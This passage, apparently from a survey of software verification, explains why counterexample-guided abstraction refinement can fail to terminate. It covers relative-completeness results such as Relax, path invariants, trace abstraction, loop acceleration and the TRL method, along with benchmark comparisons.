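If some sound refinement method ended with an answer on every program, it would do so on the translated program. A real counterexample would mean that the machine halts, and a proof of safety would mean that it runs forever. The method could then decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it halts, which no algorithm can do.

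This holds for every language of predicates and every way of choosing them. A time limit does not help, because a tool that times out gives no answer. Every sound method must leave infinitely many programs undecided, because if there were only finitely many, a programmer could complete the method by adding a table of the right answers for them. Similar reductions apply to many hybrid systems, which mix discrete switches with continuous motion.

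### No general test for the cause

A user whose tool has run for a thousand rounds would like to know whether better predicates could finish the proof or the language itself is inadequate, but no algorithm can decide this in general. Shoham (2018), in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants*, proves this for invariants built from quantifier-free linear conditions on integers, even when the program and its safety property use only such conditions. As Shoham points out, the result does not follow from the undecidability of safety. The parabola program, for example, is safe but has no invariant in the language, so deciding whether such an invariant exists is a different problem from deciding safety.

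In *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, Monniaux (2026) proves a related result with a construction much like the parabola program. His invariants are polyhedra, regions where finitely many linear inequalities all hold. He turns any counter machine into a system that carries out the machine's steps one at a time. After step t, the system moves to a point on the curve y = t(t + 1)/2 and then back down the curve to 0. It fails if y is negative when it arrives. The system never leaves the curve, so it is safe whether or not the machine halts.

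If the machine halts, the run visits only finitely many points, and Monniaux shows how to build polyhedra around them that prove safety. If the machine runs forever, no polyhedra can prove safety. Some polyhedron would have to contain points arbitrarily far along the curve, and a polyhedron that extends without limit in some direction contains a straight ray in that direction. The curve rises faster than any straight line, so the ray eventually passes below it. Walking back from a point below the curve ends at a negative y, so the polyhedron would contain a state that leads to failure. A polyhedral proof therefore exists exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide.

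Predicate abstraction is more flexible than this because it can combine regions with "or", but the question is still undecidable in general, as Shoham's result shows. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) proves that the question is undecidable for unions of polyhedra even when every step of the program is an unconditional linear update, but decidable for simple linear loops.

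Whether a suitable invariant exists is undecidable, but Monniaux notes that a computer can list all candidate invariants and check each in turn. This search will eventually find a suitable one if it exists, but will run forever if none does.

### Finding failures and proving safety

The same imbalance applies to safety. A failure always shows up after finitely many steps, so a search that tries every input and every number of steps will eventually find any failure there is. The search must alternate between inputs, since a single run might go on forever. No similar procedure can confirm every safe program. If one could, running it alongside the search for failures would always give an answer, which would again solve the halting problem.

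A long run without an answer is therefore weak evidence about whether the program is correct. *Temporal HAL-API Dependencies as a Gateway to Formal Embedded Software Development* (2025) lists three possible outcomes of checking a C program: a proof, a real counterexample or a timeout. It notes that after a timeout the program may be correct or incorrect.

A refinement loop can run forever without finding a bug, even when a short path leads to it. Suppose a program begins with a choice between Jhala and McMillan's countdown and a short branch that contains a bug. If the model checker always reports a path through the countdown when there is one, each round removes one spurious path and finds a longer one, so the tool never checks the path to the bug. Checking the shortest counterexample first prevents this. A program has only finitely many instruction sequences of each length, and each spurious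 one is permanently removed once the tool has analysed it. The abstraction keeps all real behaviour, so the path to the bug remains in it and the tool eventually checks that path.

In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems*, König, Rensink and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee of this kind for systems whose states are graphs and whose transition rules replace one part of a graph with another. These systems can simulate any Turing machine, so their safety is undecidable too. König and colleagues prove that refinement removes each spurious counterexample, that the answers are correct, and that taking the shortest counterexamples first finds every real failure. They do not prove that the loop ends on safe systems, and they state that it may not.

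The loop does end on the paper's main example, which represents lists as graphs. Each list's last node has an edge to itself, and a rule adds a new node at the end of a list. The property to prove is that no node ever has both an edge to itself and an edge to another node. The first check finds a real failure, because the starting conditions allow a node to have two edges to itself and the rule removes only one. Once the starting conditions exclude this, the tool finds one spurious counterexample, in which the rule applies twice. Adding one predicate eliminates it and lets the tool prove the property for lists of any length.

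The guarantee assumes an exact test of whether one condition on graphs implies another. No algorithm can decide this for all conditions, so König and colleagues' prototype uses only the implications its prover can prove, and it can handle only very small examples. The finite case also depended on a test for spuriousness that always finishes, which these graph systems lack.

Work on games with infinitely many states reports the same limitation. In such a game, one player tries to steer the system to a goal while the other tries to prevent it. *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (2026) points out that earlier refinement methods for these games are incomplete when the system has infinitely many bisimulation classes, which are groups of states with matching future behaviour. These methods may also fail to end if the winning strategy needs a loop with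 no fixed limit on its length.

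## Methods guaranteed to find a proof when one exists in a given language

No refinement method terminates on every program, but some have a weaker guarantee called relative completeness, which means the refinement loop terminates whenever the program has a safety proof in a given language. This rules out cases where refinement runs forever without finding a short list of predicates that would complete the proof.

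Jhala and McMillan consider proofs that are inductive invariants, built by combining predicates from the tool's language with "and", "or" and "not". They call a way of choosing predicates complete if it always finds enough predicates to prove the property whenever such an invariant exists. The tool has to find only the predicates, because the abstract check combines them. The classes that the check reaches form the smallest inductive invariant that the predicates can express, so the check succeeds if any combination of the predicates proves safety.

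### Adding every predicate in turn

One complete method needs no counterexamples. It lists all predicates, adds them one at a time and repeats the abstract check after each addition. It eventually adds the last predicate that the proof needs, and the next check succeeds. Monniaux describes a similar exhaustive search for invariants.

Jhala and McMillan mention this method but dismiss it because the work required for the abstract check grows at least exponentially with the number of predicates. Their countdown program, which copies i and j into x and y and counts both copies down together, has four variables. Suppose the list contains every equation that sets a variable equal to a constant, or to another variable plus a constant. If 0 is the only constant, there are ten such equations and up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of truth values. Allowing −1 and 1 as well makes thirty equations and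 about a billion combinations. With constants from −5 to 5 there are 110 equations, and no computer could go through 2¹¹⁰ combinations. Many combinations are contradictory, but the tool still has to detect the contradictions.

A practical method therefore has to keep the guarantee while adding few predicates that the proof doesn't need.

### Backward refinement and a perfect oracle

*Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking* (Ball, Podelski and Rajamani, 2002) compares refinement with widening, an older technique that makes an analysis finish sooner by discarding information. Suppose an analysis describes the states at the start of a program's loop as "x ≥ 0 and x ≤ n", and each pass through the loop adds 1 to x. Dropping x ≤ n leaves x ≥ 0, which covers all later passes at once. The analysis can run forever if widening drops too little, but dropping too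 much can let failure states into the description.

Ball and colleagues define widening as dropping conditions from a formula whose alternatives each join several conditions with "and". They then imagine an oracle that always knows which conditions to drop and when. No real tool could have such an oracle, but they use it as a benchmark.

The oracle-guided method works backwards from the set of failure states. It adds the states that can reach the set in one step, drops whatever conditions the oracle picks, and repeats. If the set stops growing and contains no initial state, the program is safe.

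Backward refinement also steps backwards from the failure states, but it uses no oracle and drops nothing from its formula. After each step, it takes every individual condition in the formula as a predicate and runs the abstract check. If the check fails, it goes back one more step. Ball and colleagues prove that backward refinement succeeds on every program where the oracle-guided method does.

The proof depends on how stepping backwards through an assignment changes each condition. If the assignment is x := x + 1, the condition x = 3 afterwards becomes x + 1 = 3 before it. This substitution applies to each condition separately, so dropping some conditions never causes new ones to appear later. After n steps, every condition in the oracle-guided formula therefore also occurs in the formula that backward refinement computes without dropping any. If the oracle-guided method succeeds at that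 point, the states outside its final set form an inductive invariant. Backward refinement has all the predicates that this invariant needs, so its abstract check succeeds too.

A second theorem gives the same guarantee for a tool that explores the abstraction forwards from the initial states, as long as it still collects predicates backwards.

### Stuck on x = 0, x = 1, x = 2

Collecting predicates forwards loses the guarantee. Ball and colleagues show this with the following program:

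```
x := 0
while x ≥ 0:  x := x + 1
if y = 25:
    if y ≠ 25:
        z := −1
        while z ≠ 0:  z := z − 1
        error
```

The program is safe for three separate reasons. The first loop never exits, y cannot both equal 25 and differ from it, and the last loop counts down from −1, so z never reaches 0.

Forward refinement collects predicates by following the program exactly from its initial states. It finds x = 0, then x = 1, then x = 2, and never gets past the first loop to the tests on y. However long this list becomes, all values of x not on it belong to one abstract class. That class includes both the next value the program reaches and the negative numbers, from which the loop would exit. The abstraction therefore always has a path out of the loop to the error.

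A forward analysis with an oracle avoids this problem because the oracle drops every condition on x, so the analysis gets past the loop and reaches the contradictory tests on y.

Backward refinement also has to handle a loop, the one that counts z down, but it follows every path into each program point. The loop's exit can be reached from another pass through the loop or from the assignment z := −1 just before the loop. Stepping back over this assignment turns z = 0 into −1 = 0, which no state satisfies. Many tools would discard the formula there, but Ball and colleagues keep it and continue backwards, which yields y ≠ 25 and then y = 25. After four steps the abstract check succeeds. A tool that works from spurious paths should therefore take predicates from more than the first impossible step on a path.

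The outcome also depends on how the tool writes its predicates. If it records x = 0 as the pair x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, forward refinement succeeds on this program too, because x ≥ 0 is enough to show that the first loop never exits.

The theorem's main weakness is that its oracle can drop conditions but cannot add new ones. On Jhala and McMillan's countdown program, stepping backwards gives x = 0, x = 1 and so on but never x = y, so no choice of conditions to drop leads to a proof. The theorem still holds for that program, but it doesn't guarantee that refinement will find a proof. Backward refinement can also do better than the oracle-guided method, since a predicate from one branch of a program may complete the proof of another branch.

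### Interpolants

To cover programs like the countdown, a method must get predicates such as x = y from something other than stepping back through the program. Interpolants, which follow from the first part of a spurious path and contradict the rest, can supply them. William Craig proved in 1957 that two contradictory formulas in first-order logic always have an interpolant.

The formulas for a path give each variable a new name whenever a step may change it, so when the path is cut in two, the names that both parts share refer to the variables' values at the cut. An interpolant uses only these shared names, so it is a condition on the state at the cut. Cutting the path at every step gives a sequence of interpolants, in which each interpolant and the next step together imply the following interpolant.

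*Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* explains that an invariant that proves a loop safe can serve as an interpolant at the start of every pass, on every path. An interpolant need not be an invariant, because it only has to work on one path. The chapter's example is a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. It starts with a = 0 and b = 1, and each pass replaces a with b and b with a + b. The property to prove is that a is not negative at the end. On the path with two passes, b ≥ 1 is an interpolant after the first pass, since the second pass copies b into a. But it is not inductive, because a = −5 and b = 1 satisfy it and the next value of b is −4. The condition "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0" is also an interpolant there, and it is inductive.

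If a program has an invariant in the language, every spurious path has interpolants that use only that invariant's predicates. The tool diverges when it keeps choosing interpolants that use other predicates.

### The Relax procedure

Jhala and McMillan prevent this by limiting the choice of predicates. They arrange the predicates into a sequence of languages, L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, each of which includes the one before it. Each language has finitely many predicates and allows any combination of them with "and", "or" and "not". Every predicate belongs to some language in the sequence. A natural choice is to let Lₖ contain only constants between −k and k.

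Their procedure, Relax, starts with k = 0 and no predicates, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the abstract check with the current predicates. If no abstract path reaches failure, return "safe".
2. Otherwise, take a path to failure that the current predicates cannot rule out.
3. Look for interpolants for this path in Lₖ. If there are any, add their predicates to the current set.
4. If there are none, increase k by 1.

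The completeness proof for Relax starts from the fact that a set of predicates rules out a path exactly when the path has interpolants that use only those predicates. In step 3, the current predicates have just failed to rule out the path, so its interpolants must contain at least one new predicate. Every round that doesn't return an answer therefore either adds a predicate or increases k. All the current predicates belong to Lₖ, which is finite, so Relax can run forever only if k grows without limit.

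Suppose some finite set of predicates proves the program safe. Each predicate belongs to some language, so one language, Lₘ, contains them all. They rule out every path to failure, so every such path has interpolants in Lₘ. Once k reaches m, step 3 always succeeds and k never increases again. Relax therefore terminates and returns "safe". The number of unsuccessful rounds is at most m plus the number of predicates in Lₘ.

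As written, Relax never reports a bug, because a real path to failure has no interpolants and so k would increase forever. A tool must first check whether each path is a real failure, as the refinement loop normally does.

### What happens without the constant 1

The countdown program shows why small constants help. On the path with one pass through the loop, a tool that can choose any interpolant may pick "x = i − 1 and y = j − 1" and then need a new constant for every longer path.

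L₀ allows no constant except 0, so the tool cannot write x = i − 1. Jhala and McMillan comment that the missing constant "forces us to generalize". The tool has to find a weaker formula that follows from x = i − 1 and y = j − 1 and still contradicts the rest of the path, where x = 0, i = j and y ≠ 0. The formula "if i = j, then x = y" does both. It is true after any number of passes, and it supplies the predicates i = j and x = y. Relax then proves the program safe while still restricted to L₀.

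Finding interpolants in a restricted language Lₖ requires a special prover, such as a split prover. A split prover reasons about each step of the path separately and passes a conclusion from one step to the next only if it belongs to Lₖ. It also needs a rule for weakening conclusions that fall outside Lₖ. For example, if one step yields x ≤ y − 1 and Lₖ allows only the constant 0, the prover passes on x ≤ y instead.

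With this prover and the growing languages, BLAST verified twelve of the thirteen small test programs instead of eight, each in under 30 seconds. It timed out on the other program, which needed the invariant i ≤ j ≤ 200, first available in L₂₀₀. Jhala and McMillan suggest starting from constants near the large ones in the program. This heuristic might help here, but it is not part of the guarantee.

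The prover was only slightly slower than an ordinary one on spurious paths from two large device drivers. However, this test used only L₀ and left out two paths that could not be refuted in L₀, so it gives little evidence about the overhead in larger languages.

Relax is complete only if step 3 finds interpolants in Lₖ whenever they exist. The implementation's split prover does so for rational numbers but not for integers, which most programs use, so the theorem does not fully apply to the implementation. Jhala and McMillan add two rules for integers that seem to be enough for most programs with arrays.

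### Relaxed stratification

A tool that wrongly concludes that Lₖ has no interpolants moves on to a larger language, and could repeat the mistake in every later language. Relax therefore needs an exact answer about whether each language has interpolants. Terauchi and Unno (2015) argue in *Relaxed Stratification* that this takes too much computation for many kinds of arithmetic.

One example for their exact search has five variables and a language of conditions that join two linear inequalities, with every coefficient and constant equal to −1, 0 or 1. Each condition has twelve such numbers, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possibilities at every point on the path, and the choices at neighbouring points have to fit together. Their solver doesn't try them one by one, but it has to solve non-linear constraints on the unknown numbers.

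Terauchi and Unno's remedy uses two finite languages at each stage, a base language and an extension. The tool may return interpolants from either, but it may report that it found none only if none exist in the base language. If the only interpolants use the extension, the tool is allowed to miss them.

The completeness proof still works. At each stage, all the predicates come from two finite languages, so the set of predicates can grow only finitely many times before the tool moves to the next stage. The base languages eventually include every predicate, and once the base language contains a proof, the tool never moves to another stage.

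This freedom lets the tool apply the exact search only to small pieces of the problem. Part of their method splits a path's formulas into cases without "or", solves each case exactly in the base language, and joins the answers with "and" and "or". The results may lie outside the base language, but only finitely many different conditions can arise. Another part cuts a long path into short pieces, restricts the language only at the cuts, and uses ordinary interpolation in between. This also gives finitely many results, because a program has only finitely many pieces of limited length and the conditions at the cuts come from a finite set.

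Terauchi and Unno tested the method in MoCHi, a model checker for programs in the functional language OCaml. On 318 refinement problems from 139 programs, they compared it with exact search and with unrestricted interpolation, which has no guarantee of finding a proof. Unrestricted interpolation was fastest, and the new method was nearly as fast. Exact search timed out on many problems that the other two solved quickly.

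In whole verification runs with a 100-second limit, however, none of the three methods was clearly best. Unrestricted interpolation solved slightly more programs, though it failed on some that the complete methods solved. Terauchi and Unno observe that the complete methods sometimes collected more useless predicates while working up to a large enough language, and each extra predicate makes MoCHi's abstraction much slower. On these programs, the guarantee added little time to each refinement but didn't lead to more proofs within the limit.

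### Horn clause solvers

Many recent verifiers first translate a program into constrained Horn clauses, which are implications that contain unknown conditions. The countdown program becomes three clauses about an unknown condition Inv:

- If x = i and y = j, then Inv(x, y, i, j).
- If Inv(x, y, i, j) and x ≠ 0, then Inv(x − 1, y − 1, i, j).
- If Inv(x, y, i, j), x = 0, i = j and y ≠ 0, then false.

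A solution for Inv is an inductive invariant that proves the program safe. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* distinguishes clauses solved by some set of states from clauses with a solution expressible in the language. Relative completeness concerns the second kind.

*Automated Catamorphism Synthesis for Solving Constrained Horn Clauses over Algebraic Data Types* (Katsura, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of growing finite languages to programs with lists and similar data structures. Its solver, Catalia, replaces each list with one or more integers, such as its length or the sum of its elements, and passes the resulting clauses to a solver for integers. Catalia assigns d to the empty list and al + bx + c to any other list, where x is the first element and l is the integer for the rest of the list. At first a, b, c and d must each be −1, 0 or 1, which leaves 81 possibilities.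 If none works, Catalia uses two integers per list, then three, and then wider ranges for the coefficients.

Catalia does not guarantee progress in the usual sense, because the same spurious counterexample may come back after a refinement. Checking whether a new choice of coefficients removes the counterexample can take too long, so after a time limit the solver assumes that it does. However, Catalia records conditions that the coefficients must satisfy, so it never tries the same choice twice for a given template. Since each range is finite, it must eventually find a suitable choice or move to a larger range.

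Katsura and colleagues explain how to make this method relatively complete, assuming the solvers it calls are sound and complete. No solver for Horn clauses over the integers can fully meet that assumption, because such clauses can encode two-counter machines. The guarantee still implies that any failure to finish comes from the integer solver, not from the search for coefficients. Catalia solved more satisfiable problems with data structures than other leading solvers on benchmarks from a 2024 competition, and a tool built around it won the corresponding category in 2025.

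*Flex* (2026), on a Horn clause solver that produces proofs of its answers, also proves completeness, assuming the solver's oracle is complete. This is close to an older meaning of relative completeness, in which a method succeeds if it has a perfect theorem prover. Ball and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, only requires the prover to recognise very simple implications, such as that "p and q" implies p.

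Other guarantees for Horn clauses cover less. *Symbolic Execution of Constrained Horn Clauses* (2026) proves that its procedure ends on every set of clauses that has no solution. This corresponds to finding every bug, but not to proving every safe program. Spacer, a widely used solver, explores a program's behaviour up to a bound N and then increases N. According to *Compositional Verification of Procedural Programs using Horn Clauses over Integers and Arrays* (2015), it terminates for each fixed N under a condition on how it simplifies formulas. Under that condition it can't get stuck at one bound, but it may still increase N forever.

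### Slow runs and hopeless ones

None of these guarantees helps if the language contains no proof. On the program that follows the parabola y = x², Relax with linear predicates would increase k forever, because no linear invariant proves the program safe. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) studies when the set of safe programs coincides with the set of programs that have an invariant in a given language. For a language rich enough to describe real software, these sets generally differ.

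A fixed template has the same limitation on a smaller scale. *Proving Non-termination by Program Reversal* (2021) uses a method that finds an invariant whenever one fits the template, but the user has to choose a large enough template and a high enough polynomial degree.

Even when a proof exists, a user cannot tell how long Relax will take to find it. The limit on Relax's rounds depends on m, the index of the first language that contains a proof, and nobody knows m in advance. In general, an algorithm cannot compute a time limit from the program either. If it could, a tool could run Relax for that long and, if no proof appeared, conclude that the language contains none. Shoham proved that no algorithm can decide whether a language of linear conditions on integers contains a proof.

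If Relax moves from L₄₉ to L₅₀ and its search for interpolants is exact, then L₄₉ contains no proof, since a proof there would have supplied interpolants for every path. With relaxed stratification, the same step rules out a proof only in the base language. Neither method shows whether a later language contains a proof. On the test program that needed L₂₀₀, for example, a user who saw k pass 100 could not have known that a proof existed.

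## Ruling out infinitely many counterexamples in one step

The refinement methods described so far remove one spurious path per round. They also remove longer versions of that path if the new predicates happen to work for those too, and Relax limits the available constants to make this more likely. A more direct approach is to refute a family of paths at once, such as all the paths that go round a program's loop, however many times they do so.

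### Path invariants

Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues developed one such method in *Path Invariants* (2007). Their first example is a program called FORWARD:

```
assume n ≥ 0
i := 0;  a := 0;  b := 0
while i < n:
    either  a := a + 1;  b := b + 2
    or      a := a + 2;  b := b + 1
    i := i + 1
assert a + b = 3n
```

Every pass adds 3 to a + b, so the assertion holds. Suppose a tool refines path by path and starts with the path that takes the first branch once. It can refute this path with predicates such as i = 1, a = 1 and b = 2. The path with two passes then needs new predicates, i = 2, a = 2 and b = 4, and refinement diverges, although the predicate 3i = a + b would have made it terminate.

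Beyer and colleagues turn the failed path into a small program called a path program. It has the same variables as the original, but only the locations and transitions that the path used. Since the path returned to the start of the while loop, the path program still contains a loop, but without the second branch.

An invariant generator then looks for an inductive invariant of the path program that excludes the failure. For FORWARD, it finds that 3i = a + b and a + b ≤ 3n at the start of every pass. Both conditions hold initially. A pass adds 1 to i and 3 to a + b, and it can begin only if i < n, so both conditions still hold afterwards. When the loop exits, i ≥ n, so a + b is at least 3n and therefore exactly 3n. With these predicates, the abstraction has no path to failure that uses only the first branch, however many passes the path makes.

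Refinement attaches the predicates to locations in the code, and the first path never visited the second branch. The next counterexample can therefore go through that branch and produce a second path program. The same invariant works for this program too, and because both branches preserve it, it also rules out paths that switch between them.

This gives a stronger form of progress. Beyer and colleagues prove that once the abstraction includes a path program's invariant, no later counterexample can consist only of that path program's transitions. A program with t transitions has at most 2ᵗ path programs, and none can recur. If the invariant generator always succeeded, refinement would therefore end after at most 2ᵗ rounds.

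No generator can always succeed, because a path may use every transition of the program, and then the path program is the whole program. So the method moves the problem of divergence into the search for invariants. But most path programs are much smaller than the original, so techniques that are too slow for a whole program may still work on them.

### Templates that are too weak

Beyer and colleagues' generator fills in templates, which are formulas with unknown coefficients. A simple template for FORWARD's variables i and n is p·i + q·n ≤ r. The completed formula must hold at the start, remain true after every transition and rule out the failure. These requirements become constraints on p, q and r, and a solver searches for values that satisfy them.

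Templates can include quantifiers, so the method can handle Jhala and McMillan's program that sets an array to 0 in one loop and checks it in another. The path program contains both loops, and the template has the form "for every k between one bound and another, a[k] equals some value", where the bounds and the value are linear expressions in i and n. The solver finds the invariant that every element before position i is 0.

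If the solver finds no suitable numbers, some longer run through the path program may really fail, in which case no invariant can exclude the failure. Or the program may be safe but need an invariant that doesn't fit the template.

Beyer and colleagues encountered the second problem with a program almost identical to Sharma and colleagues' two-phase example, in which y stays at 50 until x reaches 50 and then rises with x to 100. The program's invariant needs an "or", but the templates allowed only conditions joined by "and", and adding more conditions did not help.

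They solved this by keeping several copies of the loop's starting point, one for each time the path visits it. Each copy can then have a different invariant. Before the first pass it is "x = 0 and y = 50", during the first phase it is "y ≤ 50", and after the second phase begins it is "x ≤ 100 and y ≤ x". Joining the three with "or" gives a condition that excludes y > 100 at the end. But the number of copies grows with the length of the path, so a program can have infinitely many expanded path programs. The limit of 2ᵗ rounds then no longer applies, and refinement could diverge even if every search for an invariant succeeded.

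The experiments covered four small programs, each of which needed only a few refinements. On a 1.7 GHz laptop, finding an invariant took 0.05 to 0.27 seconds for FORWARD and the array check, up to 2.4 seconds for a program that splits an array into negative and non-negative numbers, and up to 2.8 seconds for the two-phase program. BLAST proved none of the four programs, and Beyer and colleagues report that it kept analysing longer paths without terminating. On the two-phase program it should in principle finish after about 100 rounds, as it does on Sharma and colleagues' version. The times cover only the search for invariants on selected paths, and the programs were chosen to illustrate the method, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it would work on ordinary software.

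### Trace abstraction

*Refinement of Trace Abstraction* (Heizmann, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2009) generalises from one path by reusing the proof that the path is impossible, instead of using an invariant generator. It treats each statement of a program as a letter and each path as a word. A finite automaton, which is a graph with labelled edges and marked start and end points, can describe a set of paths. One automaton describes all the program's paths to failure, and each refinement subtracts a set of impossible paths from it. When no paths are left, the program is safe.

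Their example is this program:

```
x := 0
y := 0
repeat any number of times:  x := x + 1
assert x ≠ −1
assert y ≠ −1
```

Suppose the first path to failure goes through the loop once and then violates the assertion about y. A prover shows that the path is impossible and supplies a sequence of interpolants:

| Statement | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|
| x := 0 | true |
| y := 0 | y = 0 |
| x := x + 1 | y = 0 |
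| test whether y = −1 succeeds | false |

The automaton has one state for each distinct condition, "true", "y = 0" and "false". It starts in "true" and accepts paths that end in "false". The statement x := x + 1 leads from "y = 0" back to "y = 0", so it becomes an edge from that state to itself. The automaton therefore accepts paths with any number of passes through the loop, including none. These paths are all impossible for the same reason, since changing x does not affect y.

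After the subtraction, the only remaining paths to failure violate the assertion about x. For the path with one pass, the prover can use the condition x ≥ 0 after each of the first three statements. Adding 1 to x preserves this condition, so the second automaton also has an edge from a state to itself and accepts paths with any number of passes. Subtracting these paths leaves none, so the proof is complete after two refinements.

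The method is sound because an edge for a statement can lead from condition A to condition B only if executing the statement in any state that satisfies A gives a state that satisfies B. No execution can therefore follow a path from "true" to "false". In the general construction, the tool looks for program locations that the path visits more than once, and it adds an edge back to an earlier condition if the prover confirms that the edge meets this requirement.

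The second refinement, however, depends on a lucky choice of condition. The prover could just as well have used x = 0 before the loop and x = 1 after one pass. Another pass would make x equal to 2, so the automaton would have no edge leading back and would accept only the path it was built from. Ruling out the next path would require x = 2, and refinement would diverge as in the earlier examples.

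Heizmann and colleagues prove that every safe program has a finite list of automata that together remove all its paths to failure. They call the argument "disappointingly simple". Every path to failure in a safe program is impossible, so a single automaton that describes all of them is enough. The theorem does not guarantee that refinement ends, because it gives no way to find that automaton.

This method has the practical advantage of keeping each proof separate. Ordinary predicate abstraction would track y = 0 and x ≥ 0 together and use a prover to work out how each statement affects every combination. Here the prover handles one path at a time, and combining the results requires only graph operations. The combined graph can still become very large, although a tool needs to build only the reachable part. Heizmann and colleagues also suggest keeping a database of automata, because an automaton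 that shows why a sequence of statements is impossible is valid for any program that contains those statements. Their paper reports no experiments.

### Replacing a loop with a formula

Acceleration describes the effect of any number of passes through a loop in a single formula, with a variable n for the number of passes. For Jhala and McMillan's countdown, where each pass subtracts 1 from x and y until x is 0, the formula is:

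x′ = x − n and y′ = y − n, provided that x < 0 or x ≥ n.

Here x′ and y′ are the values after n passes, and the proviso ensures that x is nonzero at the start of each pass. The countdown begins with x = i and y = j and ends when x′ = 0, so n must equal i. This gives y′ = j − i, which is 0 if i = j. The formula therefore covers all the paths that an ordinary tool would have to refute one by one.

To obtain such a formula, a tool needs a closed form for each variable, which is an expression for its value after n passes. The tool usually finds this by solving a recurrence equation, which relates the value after each pass to the value before it. It also needs a condition under which the loop can run n times.

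Acceleration can prove the parabola program safe, although no finite list of linear predicates can. Starting from x = 0 and y = 0, n passes through the first loop give x = n and y = n². After m passes through the second loop, x = n − m and y = (n − m)², so y = 0 when x = 0. But the formula for y multiplies variables, and no algorithm can decide all such formulas over the integers.

*Accelerating Loops with Arrays* (Frohn and Giesl, 2026) requires acceleration to be exact, meaning that the formula holds for two states and a number n if and only if n passes through the loop lead from the first state to the second. Exact acceleration can establish real failures as well as safety. In one of the paper's examples, a loop copies the first element of an array into the next 10,000 positions, and the program then wrongly asserts that some element differs from the first. An ordinary search would have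 to follow 10,000 passes to reach the assertion, but acceleration covers them in one step.

Their method gives exact formulas for array loops that meet these conditions:

- The loop body has no branches.
- The positions where it writes move in only one direction, or stay the same.
- Each value it reads comes from a place that the loop never changes, that the previous pass wrote to, or that no pass has written to yet.
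- No assignment combines a value that the previous pass wrote with one from a place that a later pass will overwrite.
- The tool can solve the resulting recurrence equations.

If the positions also change by a fixed amount each pass, the formula needs no quantifiers. Earlier methods were exact essentially only for loops that write to each array element at most once.

A loop that keeps a running total, with the body a[i+1] := a[i] + a[i+1] followed by i := i + 1, violates the fourth condition. After n passes, the element updated last is the sum of n + 1 original elements. Frohn and Giesl leave such loops to future work because their formulas cannot express a sum whose number of terms depends on n.

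A tool can accelerate each branch of FORWARD separately, but a run may switch between branches in any order. The order does not affect FORWARD's result, which depends only on how often the run takes each branch. Every run therefore has the same result as one that makes all its passes through the first branch before any through the second. In programs where the order matters, a finite set of accelerated patterns may not cover every run.

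### Learned relations

Even for the loop that repeats x := x + y, an exact formula needs multiplication, because the value of x after n iterations is x′ = x + n·y. *Infinite State Model Checking by Learning Transitive Relations* (Frohn and Giesl, 2025) avoids this by giving up exactness. Its method, Transitive Relation Learning (TRL), adds shortcuts to a system until every reachable state can be reached in a few steps.

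No fixed number of steps covers every value of a counter that increases by 1 at each step. TRL follows the counter, detects a repeated step, and learns the relation x′ > x, which covers any number of repetitions. Applying this relation twice in a row adds nothing, so TRL forbids it, along with ordinary steps that the relation already covers. When the solver cannot extend any run further, TRL has covered every reachable state, and if it has found no failure, the system is safe.

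Frohn and Giesl demonstrate this on a small system with three variables, w, x and y. While w is 0, each step adds 1 to x and y and may change w to any value. While w is 1, each step subtracts 1 from x and y. Since x and y both start at 0, they stay equal, and the system never reaches its failure states, where w = 1, x ≤ 0 and y > 0. TRL learns one relation in which x and y rise by the same amount and another in which they fall by the same amount. Every run then shrinks to at most one rise and one fall, which proves the system safe.

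Seven interpolation-based solver configurations failed on this system. They all succeeded when Frohn and Giesl changed the initial condition to x = y, which allows more starting states, but failed again when the condition was "x = y and y = 0", which describes exactly the original starting states. Interpolation can be very sensitive to how a problem is written.

TRL's relations can allow jumps the system cannot make and miss ones it can. Suppose each step adds x to y and then adds 1 to x. TRL may learn that y falls if x starts negative and that y does not fall if x starts at 0 or above. The relation for negative x allows a jump from x = −1, y = 0 to x = 10, y = −20, which the system cannot make. A failure that TRL reaches through such a jump may not be real, so TRL reports it only after confirming it with a form of acceleration that may miss some runs but never adds impossible ones.

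The relations can also fail to cover real runs. In the same example, three steps lead from x = −1, y = 0 to x = 2, y = 0. Neither relation covers this run, because it starts with a negative x but ends with y no lower than before. TRL may have to keep learning new relations for such runs and never terminate.

Frohn and Giesl compared TRL with other methods on 626 problems from the 2023 and 2024 competitions for Horn clause solvers, all in linear integer arithmetic. Each method had 300 seconds per problem. The table shows some of the results:

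| Method | Proved safe | Found a failure | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 267 | 119 | 386 |
| GSpacer, an improved version of Spacer | 287 | 86 | 373 |
| Eldarica, using CEGAR | 219 | 79 | 298 |
| Bounded search with acceleration | 142 | 130 | 272 |
| Golem's predicate abstraction, using CEGAR | 160 | 93 | 253 |
| Golem's bounded search | 34 | 111 | 145 |

Bounded search, which examines all runs up to some length and then increases the length, found almost as many failures as TRL but proved few systems safe. Adding acceleration increased both numbers, and also adding TRL's inexact relations nearly doubled the number of safety proofs. TRL solved 88 more problems than Eldarica, the better of the two CEGAR tools. TRL's own developers made the comparison, but they used problems from public competitions and included the strongest rival they knew of, which proved more systems safe than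 TRL did.

### Time limits and portfolios

Since all these methods can run forever, users set a time limit and accept "unknown" as a possible answer. In Frohn and Giesl's experiment, TRL left 240 of the 626 problems unsolved (about 38%), and Eldarica left 328 (about 52%). These figures may include failures other than divergence, since a tool can also run out of memory, give up, or need more than 300 seconds for a proof it would eventually find.

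The experiment suggests that a portfolio, which runs several methods on the same problem in parallel or in turn and takes the first answer, would solve more problems. GSpacer solved 19 problems that no other method solved, and Eldarica solved 7 such problems. The counts of problems that only one method solved imply that the ten main algorithms together solved at least 423, compared with TRL's 386. To match that total, a portfolio would have to give each algorithm its full 300 seconds, which could take up to 50 minutes per problem on a single processor.

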